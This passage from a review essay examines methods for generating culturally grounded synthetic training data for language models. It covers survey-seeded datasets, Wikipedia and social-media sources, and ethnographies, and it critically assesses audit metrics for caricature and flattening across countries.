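| None, with role-play prompt | 64.96 | 36.73 | 3.36 | 59.44 |
| CultureLLM | 65.49 | 34.79 | 3.12 | 58.32 |
| CulturePark | 57.83 | 34.41 | 3.11 | 56.57 |
| CultureSPA | 62.00 | 36.25 | 3.11 | 56.83 |
| Merged human-made datasets | 64.69 | 40.11 | 3.35 | 60.43 |
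| CAReDiO | 65.26 | 40.20 | 3.87 | 62.51 |

CAReDiO had the best average, but all three older synthetic datasets did worse on average than the role-play prompt, which needs no training. CultureLLM's data gave the closest match with the WVS, but it is made from WVS questions, so it had an advantage on that test.

CAReDiO beat the role-play prompt by 3.1 points with Qwen, 1.4 with the larger Gemma 3 27B and 1.0 with GPT-4.1. About two thirds of the lead with Qwen came from the open answers, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded. CAReDiO's training samples are about four times as long as CultureLLM's, so its answers may have scored higher partly because they were fuller. People from the United States, China, Japan and Poland also preferred CAReDiO's answers, so the gain is less likely to come only from how Gemini grades, though people may like longer answers too.

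Yao and colleagues also tested whether the method distinguishes between China, Japan and Korea. Their models matched the intended country's survey answers better than CulturePark's models did, and matched its neighbours' answers less well. They count both results as progress. The better match clearly is, but a model that exaggerated the differences between the three countries would also match the neighbours' answers less well.

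### Training on the groups a model gets most wrong

In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele used the survey in a more targeted way. They measured which groups a model portrays least accurately and trained it on those groups' real answers. The study covers China, the United States and Slovakia, which is used in place of Poland. They divided each country's respondents by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, and kept the 63 groups with at least ten people. A model then answered the question about God 100 times as a persona from each group.

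They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divided it by 9, the largest possible value:

W = (1/9) · Σ |F(*i*) − G(*i*)|, summed over *i* from 1 to 9.

F(*i*) is the share of real people who answered *i* or lower, and G(*i*) is the share of the model's answers that are *i* or lower. If half of the people answer 1, half answer 10, and the model always answers 5, the distance is 0.5.

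The Polish model Bielik, with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five American groups. When it played American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90% of its answers were 5, while 37% of the real men had answered 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on 1,180 examples, each pairing a question unrelated to religion with the group's most common answer. The average distance for the five groups fell by 16.8%, from 0.342 to 0.284, and all five improved.

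The same method failed with Qwen3-4B. This Chinese model did worst on Chinese groups, and training on 1,003 of their answers increased the distance by 13.9% on average. With only five groups, that increase could be due to chance.

Bielik's improvement also came with worse portrayals of Chinese personas. Its distance for them rose by 50.2% on average, with increases for 20 of the 23. The five groups it portrayed worst were all American before training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards.

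The training seems to have pushed answers up the scale for everyone, as Czolgowski and Iyasele acknowledge. They conclude that the model learned something general about how these Americans answer surveys, because the training data had no questions about religion. But learning about Americans in particular would not explain why the model's answers for elderly Chinese people became more religious. Every training example came from an American persona, so the model could not learn from them to treat countries differently.

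Training on several countries together might prevent this, but the evidence is mixed. CultureSPA's joint model slightly outperformed its separate ones, while CultureLLM's did worse. The September study covered only one question and three countries, so its exact percentages matter less than its finding that a correction for one country can harm another.

### What a survey can and can't supply

Bielik's answers for American men show why surveys are useful. A developer could add a job, a hobby and a life story to the persona, and the model might still answer 5, because none of these details show how many such men think God is very important. The WVS provides that information because its interviewers asked them. Of the methods here, only those that keep human answers can add such information. CultureSPA and CAReDiO can at best draw out information already in the model.

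Developers could use a single respondent as the seed, with that person's age, region and full set of answers, instead of reducing a country to one answer. A large sample of such seeds would include minority views about as often as they occur and preserve which views tend to go together in one person.

The reliance on researchers' questions is harder to fix. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), which tests adding written descriptions and scenarios to survey data, found that training on the WVS alone can make cultures more alike and interfere with a model's factual knowledge. Even an accurate answer contains little that a generator could use in a story. One of CultureLLM's questions asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. People in two countries might agree equally strongly, even if parents in one move in with the eldest son and daughters in the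 other take turns visiting.

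## Do local narratives and ethnographic sources work better than survey answers?

Stories and descriptions of local life contain details that survey answers leave out, so they should make better seeds, and some evidence suggests they do. But the most direct comparison uses a score that would be perfect if every culture came out the same. Developers also mostly use encyclopedia pages, etiquette guides and social media comments, many of them in English. Few people, if any, seem to have generated training data from ethnographies, the detailed accounts that researchers write after living among the people they describe.

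### Survey answers, Wikipedia and etiquette stories

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues compared three sources of training data for ten cultures, using small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's responses while its original weights stay fixed.

The first source was the reworded WVS questions from CultureLLM. The second was one Wikipedia article per culture, such as "Culture of Turkey". The third was *NormAd* (2024), a collection of short situations in English about etiquette in 75 countries. Its rules come from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work, and people checked the results. In one British example, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting, and then asks when she should leave so that she doesn't overstay. The model has to classify her behaviour as socially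 acceptable or not.

The adapters then took CultureLLM's content moderation tests. If an adapter has learned something specific to Korea, it should do better on the Korean tests than the other nine adapters do. A score called C-DIST measures how close the adapters come to this ideal. Write M(*i*,*j*) for the F1 score of culture *i*'s adapter on culture *j*'s tests. Then, for *n* cultures,

C-DIST = (1/*n*) · Σ M(*i*,*i*) / max M(*j*,*i*), summed over cultures *i*, with the maximum taken over all adapters *j*.

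For example, if the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean tests and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. If every culture's own adapter scores highest on that culture's tests, C-DIST is 1. The table shows each model's C-DIST and its average F1 score as a percentage.

| Training data | Llama C-DIST | Llama F1 | Gemma C-DIST | Gemma F1 | Qwen C-DIST | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
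| None | – | 30.0 | – | 40.4 | – | 49.1 |
| WVS | 0.76 | 29.6 | 0.81 | 39.2 | 0.92 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 35.4 | 0.83 | 36.7 | 0.89 | 44.2 |
| Etiquette stories | 0.85 | 38.4 | 0.79 | 37.1 | 0.91 | 48.3 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 0.80 | 37.3 | 0.90 | 46.0 |
| WVS and etiquette stories | 0.89 | 40.9 | 0.83 | 40.0 | 0.94 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 0.73 | 37.9 | 0.86 | 44.1 |

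Adding the etiquette stories to the survey data raised C-DIST for all three models, though by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia instead raised it slightly for Llama and lowered it slightly for the other two. Combining all three sources gave Llama the same score as survey data alone and gave Gemma and Qwen their lowest scores. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only for the etiquette stories, and strongly for only one model. They mention a single random seed, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

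The Wikipedia result is also weak evidence against encyclopedias, because several articles were about the wrong country. The survey answers for English came from the United States, those for Portuguese from Brazil, and those for Spanish from Argentina and Mexico, but the articles described England, Portugal and Spain.

### A perfect score for ten identical adapters

C-DIST has a more basic problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. It measures how close each culture's own adapter comes to the best one on that culture's tests, but not how much the adapters differ. If all ten adapters were identical, they would all get the same score on the Korean tests, so the Korean adapter would match the best one and contribute 1. The same would be true for every other culture, so C-DIST would be a perfect 1.0 even though the adapters had learned no cultural differences.

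The detailed results for Llama suggest that this matters in practice. With survey data alone, the home adapter was best on two of the ten tests, while the Spanish adapter was best on eight, including the Arabic and Bengali ones. According to the paper's text, however, every adapter improved on the Spanish tests, so the table's labels may be wrong. Adding the etiquette stories raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89, but the home adapter was then best on only one test.

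If the printed labels are right, the home adapter reached 76% of the best score on average with survey data alone, while the other nine reached 72%. With the stories added, these figures were about 88% and 80%. The home advantage therefore doubled from 4 to about 8 percentage points, which is real progress. But adapters trained on other cultures matched about two thirds of the home adapter's rise in C-DIST.

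On F1, no training mixture beat the untrained version of Gemma or Qwen. Only Llama clearly improved, and it had started with the most trouble answering in the required format. Before training, 21.2% of its answers were invalid, meaning it wrote nonsense or failed to choose an option. This fell to 10.8% after training on the survey and 8.9% after training on the survey and the stories, so some of Llama's gain probably came from following instructions better.

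However, this can't explain why the stories helped Llama more than the survey did. Training on the stories alone left slightly more invalid answers than training on the survey, but gave a much higher F1 score. The stories may have taught the model something about the cultures. They may also have been better practice for the tests, because judging whether behaviour in a story is acceptable is similar to judging whether a post is offensive. Training the Korean adapter on Turkish stories would help separate the two explanations.

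The survey data may have helped the mixture in a similar way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's score fell from 45.4 to 19.6 after training on the stories alone, and 72% of its answers were invalid. After training on the stories and the survey together, it scored 50.4 with no invalid answers. The survey questions are also multiple choice, so they probably kept the model answering in that format.

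This experiment fairly tests whether short scenarios add something to survey answers, and for Llama they did. It doesn't test local narratives in the usual sense, because none of the three sources has people from the culture telling stories about their own lives. The characters Elena and Tom mostly illustrate a rule from a reference work.

### Questions built from Indian Wikipedia pages

A Wikipedia page in Tamil comes closer to a local source, because volunteers write it for people who read Tamil. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used such pages to generate training data in 13 South Asian languages and English. The generator, Qwen3-235B, reads a page and writes a question or task based on it, then the answer. Other systems give the generator much less source material. One prompt in *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate text in Indian languages, contains a persona, a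 language and an instruction to write an article with relevant Indian norms, so all the norms have to come from the generator.

Only about 374,000 of the Updesh dataset's 9.5 million examples, or 4%, are questions explicitly about Indian culture. About 7.3 million are maths problems, puzzles and other reasoning tasks from English datasets, nearly all translated by Llama 3.1 405B. Chitale and colleagues think translation is good enough for these because reasoning depends little on culture. The remaining 2.2 million, which include the cultural questions, come from the Wikipedia-based process.

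A program found topics for the cultural questions by starting from Wikipedia's category "Culture of India" and the matching categories for each state, then following their subcategories two or three levels down. It collected 26,800 items on subjects such as festivals, food, architecture and religious practice. There are almost exactly 14 times as many cultural questions as items, which suggests that all 14 languages have questions about the same items. If so, a student model would learn about India as a whole in Punjabi and in Malayalam, but not what Punjabi speakers in particular know or care about.

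Fifteen native speakers, all graduates, checked 2,000 examples in five of the languages. They gave about 10,000 ratings from 0 to 2, and only 27 were 0. This is reassuring about basic quality, but it doesn't show how many examples were merely passable. GPT-4o also rated the examples, and its ratings matched theirs 96% to 98% of the time on whether a text was toxic, but only 45% to 60% of the time on fluency and on whether a persona stayed consistent. Random choices among three scores would match a third of the time, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o alone could miss many of the problems that native speakers notice.

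Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may cover urban practices better than rural or minority ones. A generator that sticks closely to its pages will reproduce any such gap, and reviewers cannot find customs that are missing from the source.

They also tested what each part of the data contributed, using Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. On comprehension tests in Indian languages, Llama scored 28.6 without further training, 41.5 after training on the reasoning data and 48.5 after training on the Wikipedia-based data. Phi-4 scored 56.2, 56.8 and 59.2. Chitale and colleagues take such results as proof that their approach is better than translation. But the reasoning and Wikipedia-based data differ in their tasks and in the model that generated them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local sources.

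In a second test, more relevant to culture, seven versions of Phi-4 answered practical questions of the kind people in India ask, and GPT-4o compared their answers. The version trained only on Wikipedia-based data won 52% of its comparisons, and the one trained only on reasoning data won 46%. However, the reasoning version had the higher Elo rating, which can depend on the order of the comparisons.

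| Training data for Phi-4 | Comparisons won | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Updesh, shorter training texts | 71% | 1696 |
| IndicAlign, an earlier Indian dataset | 67% | 1659 |
| Updesh | 62% | 1607 |
| Updesh, reasoning data only | 46% | 1537 |
| Updesh, Wikipedia-based data only | 52% | 1483 |

The best version used the same data as the third but halved the maximum length of each training text. This raised the win rate by nine percentage points, more than the gap between the Wikipedia-based data and the reasoning data. These results are therefore weak evidence that local sources made a large difference, especially since GPT-4o was the only judge.

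### When people and a model start from the same list

Besides checking generated text, native speakers can write their own. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) directly compares questions that native speakers and a model wrote from the same seeds. The questions are in Indonesian and Sundanese, a language of West Java with 34 million speakers. They were mainly for testing models, but the comparison applies equally to training data.

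Putri and colleagues chose 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. They hired 12 native speakers from Java and Bali to write multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each had spent at least 15 years in the region whose language they wrote in. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from the same concepts. It also adapted questions from an English dataset to Indonesia, and the researchers translated these into Sundanese with Google Translate. They checked samples of the generated questions and counted even a typing error as a fault.

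| Share without any error | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted from English | 75% | 15% |
| Questions written directly | 69% | 51% |
| Answer options adapted from English | 63% | 39% |
| Answer options written directly | 93% | 59% |

Most of the errors in the directly written Indonesian questions were small slips, such as typos. The Sundanese ones had more serious problems, including unnatural sentences. In almost a third of cases, the answer options were in the wrong language, usually Indonesian. This error could damage training by teaching a student model to switch to the national language when somebody addresses it in a regional one.

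Adapting questions from English caused a different kind of problem. The model sometimes produced clever equivalents, such as volcanic ashfall for snow, but it used the komodo dragon far more often than any other replacement, for example in place of a beaver. Each change is acceptable by itself because komodos live in Indonesia, so a reviewer who read one question at a time would have no reason to object. But the finished dataset would make it seem that Indonesians talk about komodos a lot.

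*C-Mining* (2026) warns about this risk more generally. It argues that a model asked to choose cultural seeds tends to pick famous symbols, and that it often drifts back to a Western point of view when it expands good seeds into longer material.

Giving GPT-4 Turbo a human-written list of concepts avoided the first problem, but its questions still lacked depth. For the concept of crackers, an Indonesian writer asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a kind of cracker. The model generated a question about the main ingredient of crackers, which is reasonable but not specific to Indonesia. People also used unusual food words that the model never produced, such as *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca flour.

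Putri and colleagues count 8,596 different words in the human questions and 6,677 in the generated ones, though much of that gap may exist because the human set has about a third more questions. Most of the models they tested did better on the generated questions, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the sets. If a model can already answer the generated questions, training on them can't add much to its knowledge of Indonesia.

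The study used a model from 2023. Newer models probably write better Sundanese, but that wouldn't necessarily lead them to write questions about *kerupuk rambak*.

### Comments from people who were surprised

Social media has plenty of the small details that encyclopedias leave out. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts tagged with "cultural difference" or "culture shock". They turned these into almost 12,000 short descriptions of what people in a given group do, and produced another 11,000 from the discussion site Reddit. According to one entry, Norwegians, including children, eat sweets only on Saturdays. This detail could make a generated story about a Norwegian family more convincing.

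One language model extracts the group, the setting and the behaviour from each comment, and records whether the commenter agrees that people behave this way. A program then groups similar comments and drops groups with fewer than five comments. Another model summarises each remaining group as an entry, which gets an agreement score equal to the share of its comments that agree. The Norwegian entry scores 0.8, and an entry about Australians not tipping scores 0.5.

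The agreement score is a good idea because it records disagreement within a culture, which CultureLLM and CulturePark discard. But it measures agreement among commenters, who may not belong to the group. The summarising model also had instructions to keep only the dominant opinion where comments conflict, so the text that a student model would learn from gives mainly one side even when the score shows disagreement.

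The choice of tags affects what gets into the collection. Shi and colleagues note that people tend to post when something surprises or shocks them, so the collection probably exaggerates differences and leaves out ordinary or widely shared habits. Many comments also describe a place from the outside, like the entry about Americans in France puzzled by electricity bills. Such a dataset could lead to caricature even if every comment were true.

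Human checks were limited. Four annotators looked at 200 entries from each site and found that at least 93% could be traced to other information online. They didn't check whether the entries were true, because personal experiences are hard to verify. Stereotypes are also easy to trace online, so this check doesn't remove them. In a later test, two experts chose the more culturally aware of two answers, and Shi and colleagues say this was difficult partly because the experts didn't come from the cultures being judged.

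Fine-tuning Mixtral, an open model from 2023, on the collection had small effects. Its score on held-out entries rose from 66.9 to 67.5, and on a test based on WVS questions, the similarity of its answers to real ones rose from 79.5 to 81.8. A second version, trained to prefer some answers to others, scored higher on the held-out entries, at 68.7. But on a separate test of how Americans and Indians interpret situations, its scores fell from 59.9 to 56.3 for the United States and from 60.8 to 55.4 for India.

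Other developers look for cultural material in larger collections of text, usually using English sources or search queries. *CRAFT* (2024) generates instructions about three regions from English text and lists its reliance on English as a limitation. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) searches the web for material suited to a particular task. It writes all its search queries in English, though it can write training examples in another language when the retrieved pages are in that language. Pham, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CultureInstruct*, also aim to collect cultural instructions at scale to reduce bias. A bigger collection should cover more groups, but a search that starts in English will mostly find what people have chosen to explain to English speakers.

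### Ethnographies and the people they describe

According to *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), anthropologists distinguish thin from thick descriptions of culture. A thin description would say that Norwegian children eat sweets on Saturdays. A thick one would explain what the custom means to the family, who enforces it, and what happens when a grandmother breaks it. Etiquette guides and short database entries are mostly thin. Ethnographers aim for thick description, so their work should make excellent seeds for synthetic data.

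Licensing can make these sources hard to use. The best-known collection, eHRAF World Cultures, requires an institutional licence. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) used texts from the collection but could not redistribute them. A developer who generated training data from the same texts might have trouble publishing it, and outsiders could not then check the generated stories against their sources.

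As the title suggests, the models in that study also had trouble labelling what the texts described. A model that misreads a ritual will probably write a misleading story about it. A model that reads the texts better might solve this problem, but the licence would still be an obstacle.

Asking people directly is slower, but it lets them decide what is worth describing. Some projects already do this in part. *CIDAR* (2024) contains 10,000 Arabic instructions with answers that native speakers adjusted to fit Arab culture. *CARE* (2025) collects judgements of answers to cultural questions from native speakers who have lived in the culture for more than five years. SEADialogues had native speakers rate its finished conversations. In most of these cases, though, people judge or correct existing material, so they have less influence over which subjects come up.

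*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) uses no generative AI for its cultural content, and its researchers report obtaining informed consent. Shi and colleagues followed the platforms' terms and removed personal information, which protects commenters' privacy but doesn't involve asking for their consent. The Igbo dataset is for testing models, however, and training a model on it would make it unreliable as a test of that model.

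The usual argument for generating text instead is that it costs less. Putri and colleagues spent a little over $3,000 on about 3,000 human-written questions, or roughly a dollar each. At that price, most projects could afford a few thousand questions but not a million. A developer could pay local people to write the seeds, including stories and lists of concepts, and have a generator expand them. Local people would then need to compare questions across a sample of the whole dataset, since checking them one at a time would not reveal that too many mention komodos.

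## Does the generated data resemble real populations or stereotypes of them?

Audits of generated survey answers have found both caricature and flattening, and the prompt seems to determine which one occurs. When a prompt names only a country, models can greatly exaggerate the differences between countries. When it also includes a detailed persona that a program sampled without regard to the country, the answers differ too little between countries. The usual measures of fidelity hardly detect either problem. There is less evidence from people who know the places, and it doesn't favour the models.

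Most of these audits use questionnaires because researchers can compare the generated answers with real ones. A questionnaire is probably an easier test than a story, as the TALES results from India suggest.

### Putting a number on caricature and flattening

Chae and colleagues, in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, take the idea of caricature from a 2023 paper by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang on simulations that exaggerate stereotypical differences. They cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson on flattening, who warned in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups. This flattening is a loss of variety within a group, whereas Chae and colleagues study the loss of differences between countries.

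To measure both errors, they start from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and R, with M halfway between them,

JSD = ½ · Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ R · log₂(R/M), summed over the possible answers.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The calculation then goes as follows:

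1. For each question, average the countries' answers, giving every country the same weight.
2. Calculate the JSD between each country's answers and this average.
3. Average the results over all countries and questions. This is the Cultural Divergence (CD).
4. Divide the CD of the generated answers by the CD of the real ones. This is Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP).

A CDP of 100% means that countries in the generated data differ from one another as much as the real ones do. A lower value means the data understates those differences (flattening), and a higher value means it exaggerates them (caricature).

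In the earlier example, 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B say yes, so the average is 50%. Each country's JSD from that average is 0.0303. If everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no, the JSD rises to 0.3113, which gives a CDP of about 1,030%. The table also shows the usual fidelity error, the JSD between each country's generated answers and its real ones.

| Generated answers | Yes in A | Yes in B | Fidelity error | CDP |
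|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the real ones | 70% | 30% | 0 | 100% |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 0.169 | 1,030% |
| Flattening | 50% | 50% | 0.030 | 0% |
| Countries swapped | 30% | 70% | 0.119 | 100% |

Of the three wrong versions, the flattened one has by far the smallest error, even though it contains no difference between the countries. The swapped version has a perfect CDP, even though it gets both countries wrong. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP ignores the direction of differences, and they warn against using it as a general quality score.

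CDP also makes errors look larger than they are. In the caricature, the gap between the countries grows two and a half times, from 40 to 100 percentage points, but CDP grows tenfold. Chae and colleagues tested this by altering real WVS answers. CDP fell to 62% when they moved every country 20% of the way towards the average, and to 15% when they moved every country 60% of the way. A CDP of 15% can therefore mean that countries keep about 40% of their real distance from the average.

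### Three prompts and two opposite errors

Chae and colleagues then audited four openly released models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion, and Llama 2 with 13 billion. The models answered six WVS questions as people from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The questions covered respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. The models also took a 50-item personality test as people from Argentina, Australia and India. For each country, every model produced 300 respondents with each of three methods:

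- **Country only.** The prompt tells the model that it is "an average human being" who was born in the country and lives there.
- **Persona Hub style.** The researchers take a one-line persona from Persona Hub and add the country. The model expands this into a profile with a name, age, birthplace and personality, and then answers as that character.
- **DeepPersona style.** A program fills in a template with more than twenty attributes, including income, religion, political leaning and cultural identity.

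The table gives the results for the WVS questions, with the fidelity error first and CDP second.

| Model | Country only | Persona Hub style | DeepPersona style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.402, 289% | 0.331, 99% | 0.339, 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.297, 461% | 0.181, 68% | 0.133, 28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.247, 439% | 0.123, 61% | 0.085, 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.251, 184% | 0.189, 44% | 0.224, 14% |

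Across both questionnaires, CDP was 184% to 501% for the country-only prompt, 44% to 99% for Persona Hub-style personas and 14% to 59% for DeepPersona-style ones. The DeepPersona style had the smallest error in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, but it reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight. Chae and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the generation with two other random seeds.

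The caricature may come less from stereotypes than from the word "average". A model that plays an average Kenyan 300 times probably gives nearly the same answer each time. If 52% of people say yes in one country and 48% in another, a model that always gives the majority answer will produce 100% and 0%. The loss of variety within each country would then exaggerate the difference between them, and CDP can't distinguish this from the model having a distorted idea of Kenya.

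### How a good match can erase the differences

Real countries differ little on these questions. The CD of the human WVS answers is 0.022, whereas the typical fidelity error of the generated answers was 0.235, more than ten times as large. A program that ignored the country and always reproduced the six-country average would have an error of 0.022, lower than all twelve results in the table, even though it would remove every difference between the countries.

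Most of the error must come from mistakes that a method could fix without knowing about any particular country. For example, if a model makes simulated people in every country too willing to sign petitions, a method that makes them all more reluctant will bring the answers closer to real ones in all six countries. The DeepPersona style can therefore match real answers better than the country-only prompt and still make Kenya and Germany too alike.

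Perfect fidelity would remove the conflict, since answers that match every country exactly also have a CDP of 100%. But as long as generators are far from perfect, a developer who chooses a method by its fidelity could easily choose the one that loses most of the differences between countries.

CDP also needs a second check, because opposite errors can cancel out in the average. Gemma had a nearly ideal score of 99% with Persona Hub-style personas, even though Kenya was nearly twice as far from the six-country average as it should have been (0.051 instead of 0.027) and India and Australia were less than half as far as they should have been. Gemma's fidelity error was also one of the largest in the table. A student model trained on such data would learn an exaggerated picture of Kenya and too little of what distinguishes India.

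### What the audit can't settle

DeepPersona-style personas probably caused strong flattening because Chae and colleagues' program drew attributes without regard to country, which they mention as a limitation. Simulated Kenyans and Germans therefore had roughly the same mix of religions, incomes and political views. Doan and colleagues had the same problem when they drew jobs independently of region. The result is a reason for developers to be careful about how they sample personas, but it is weak evidence about whether detail itself causes flattening. Nemotron-Personas would make a fairer test because its demographic facts vary by country.

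All the prompts were in English, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. The personality results are less reliable than the WVS ones because they cover only three countries and the real differences between those countries were about a fifth as large. The human answers for that test also came from a personality-test website, whose visitors may not be typical of people in India or Argentina.

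The caricature seems to contradict the finding by Xu, Zhang and colleagues that models playing people from five countries gave answers that were too alike, but the two studies use different human references. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared the models with each country's most common answer, which in the two-country example is yes for A and no for B. A generator that always gave those answers would match that reference perfectly, but its CDP would be 1,030%.

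Training data is better judged against the full distribution of a population's answers. By that standard, giving everyone from a country the same typical answer is a stereotype, even when that answer is accurate for the country as a whole. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a similar fault in models that simulate respondents to the European Social Survey.

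### Writing values into the persona

A developer could avoid stock answers by stating a persona's values in the prompt instead of leaving the model to infer them from a nationality. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026; not the Greco at NVIDIA) tried this in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, using ten variables from the World Values Survey, including religiosity, trust, happiness and national pride. The levels of these variables gave 93,312 combinations. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B wrote a persona for every combination and then answered survey questions as each persona.

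Greco and colleagues used the answers to place the personas on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. The personas covered a much wider area than countries do. This is expected because a country's position is an average, and individuals vary far more than averages do.

Much of this spread comes from the prompt. Positions on the map depend on ten survey indicators, including happiness, trust and national pride, and the personas already state their attitudes to most of these subjects. A persona described as happy and trusting is therefore placed where the map puts happy, trusting people. Like the example of the Alfie Bell persona with its numerical trust score, this result mainly shows that a model can follow a description.

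The country, age and job that gpt-oss-20B chose for each persona are more informative. It placed most personas in North America and Europe, most often in the United States. More than a fifth worked in education, and their ages were concentrated between 30 and 49. The personas were this uneven even though the settings covered every combination of values equally.

Greco and colleagues also compared the personas' answers to 36 WVS questions with those of real people. They grouped people by continent, urban or rural home, and education, and scored each group as 1 minus the average distance between the two sets of answers. The average score was 0.79, which they describe as strong alignment, and it was similar with Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But a score near 0.8 doesn't show that the groups kept their differences, because flattening would score 0.80 in the two-country example, where 50% is 20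 points away from both 70% and 30%.

The groups are also very broad. About a third of the personas are in a single group, urban graduates in Europe, which includes people from both Lisbon and Helsinki. Combinations of values that are rare in real populations appear as often among the personas as ordinary ones, so Greco and colleagues suggest reweighting the personas to match real populations.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by starting from real people. It turns each WVS respondent's answers into a short description of that person's values, samples these descriptions from the target country, and combines the answers the model gives for them. The study reports more accurate predictions of national answers, particularly for countries whose values the models represent poorly. This is a promising way to get both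 fidelity and real differences, because a country's mix of values comes from its own people. However, the details of how someone with those values would speak or run a household still come from the generator.

### When only the nationality changes

Developers often localise a persona by changing only its country and language. Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested this in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, using 12 personas of patients with depression that earlier researchers had written in English and validated. From these, they made American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions, which spoke English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi respectively. GPT-4o mini played a therapist and interviewed each patient in five short sessions.

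A judge model then read the conversations of two patients and decided which was more severely depressed. With 12 patients, there are 66 possible pairs in each language. The table shows how often the judges were right, leaving out ties. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | English | Bengali | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
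| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 63% | 67% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% | 65% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 71% | 73% | 80% |

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the labels makes the symptoms less distinct, but they can't tell whether the conversations or the judges are weak. The results partly settle this, because all five judges read the same conversations. GPT-4o mini judged 92% of the Bengali pairs correctly, so most of the information about severity must have been in the text. Llama scored 45%, mainly because it failed to pick up that information. Some information may still have been lost, since even the two best judges did worse outside English, but GPT-4o mini got only six fewer of the 66 pairs right in Mandarin than in English.

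A high score wouldn't show that the patients were culturally convincing. People in different countries may describe depression differently, yet an American patient's words, translated literally into Bengali, could pass the test easily. Xu and Abdullah acknowledge this limitation, and they had no clinicians or native speakers check the conversations.

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) used written accounts from an older international survey, in which students described events that had made them feel one of seven emotions, such as anger, guilt or shame. The sample was 350 events from each of 15 countries, all in English translation. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, named the emotion they would feel as a person from each country.

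Changing the persona's nationality had little effect on overall accuracy, which was between 70% and 76% for most of the models. Matching the persona to the writer's country helped only in some cases. Mistral identified 45% of the Chinese students' emotions when it played a Chinese person and 48% when it played a Brazilian. The writer's country mattered more than the persona's. Events from China and Zambia were hard for every model whichever persona it played, perhaps partly because some meaning was lost when the texts were translated.

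These accuracy figures measure fidelity only for the matched pairs of persona and writer, because the correct answer is always the emotion the writer reported. An Indian student might feel shame about something that made a Swiss student feel guilty, but an Indian persona would be marked wrong for saying so.

The models chose shame more often when they played Chinese people. Turdubaeva and Lee point out that this agrees with psychological research on collectivist societies, where shame helps hold groups together. A pattern that is true on average can still become a stereotype if a generator applies it to everyone. Checking whether that happened would require comparing how often Chinese personas and Chinese students chose shame, and how much answers varied within each group.

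A study of GPT-4o raises the possibility that cultural background hardly affects a persona's answers. In *Beyond words* (*Big Data & Society*, 2026), Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues had the model complete questionnaires on psychological needs and human values in the roles of many different people. They conclude that it has implicit theories about how a person with given characteristics would respond, and that it applies them fairly consistently, even to a new questionnaire that it couldn't have seen in training.

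According to *Beyond Words*, a summary by the company Symanto, the study used 7,290 personas that varied in gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and personality. Cultural background reportedly made almost no difference to the personas' needs or values. The summary also says that the model reproduced seven of the nine compatibilities between values that psychologists expect, but only seven of the twelve conflicts. The conflicts it missed involved social change and minority views.

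I'd treat this account cautiously because Symanto promotes its own products on the page, and its *Can scaling synthetic personas fix AI bias?* calls the study the company's own research. The summary also describes crossing seven life stages with other features, but 7,290 isn't divisible by seven, so it must be simplifying the design. If the claim is right, it matters more for values than for needs, because psychological needs may well be similar everywhere, while the WVS has found large differences in values between countries.

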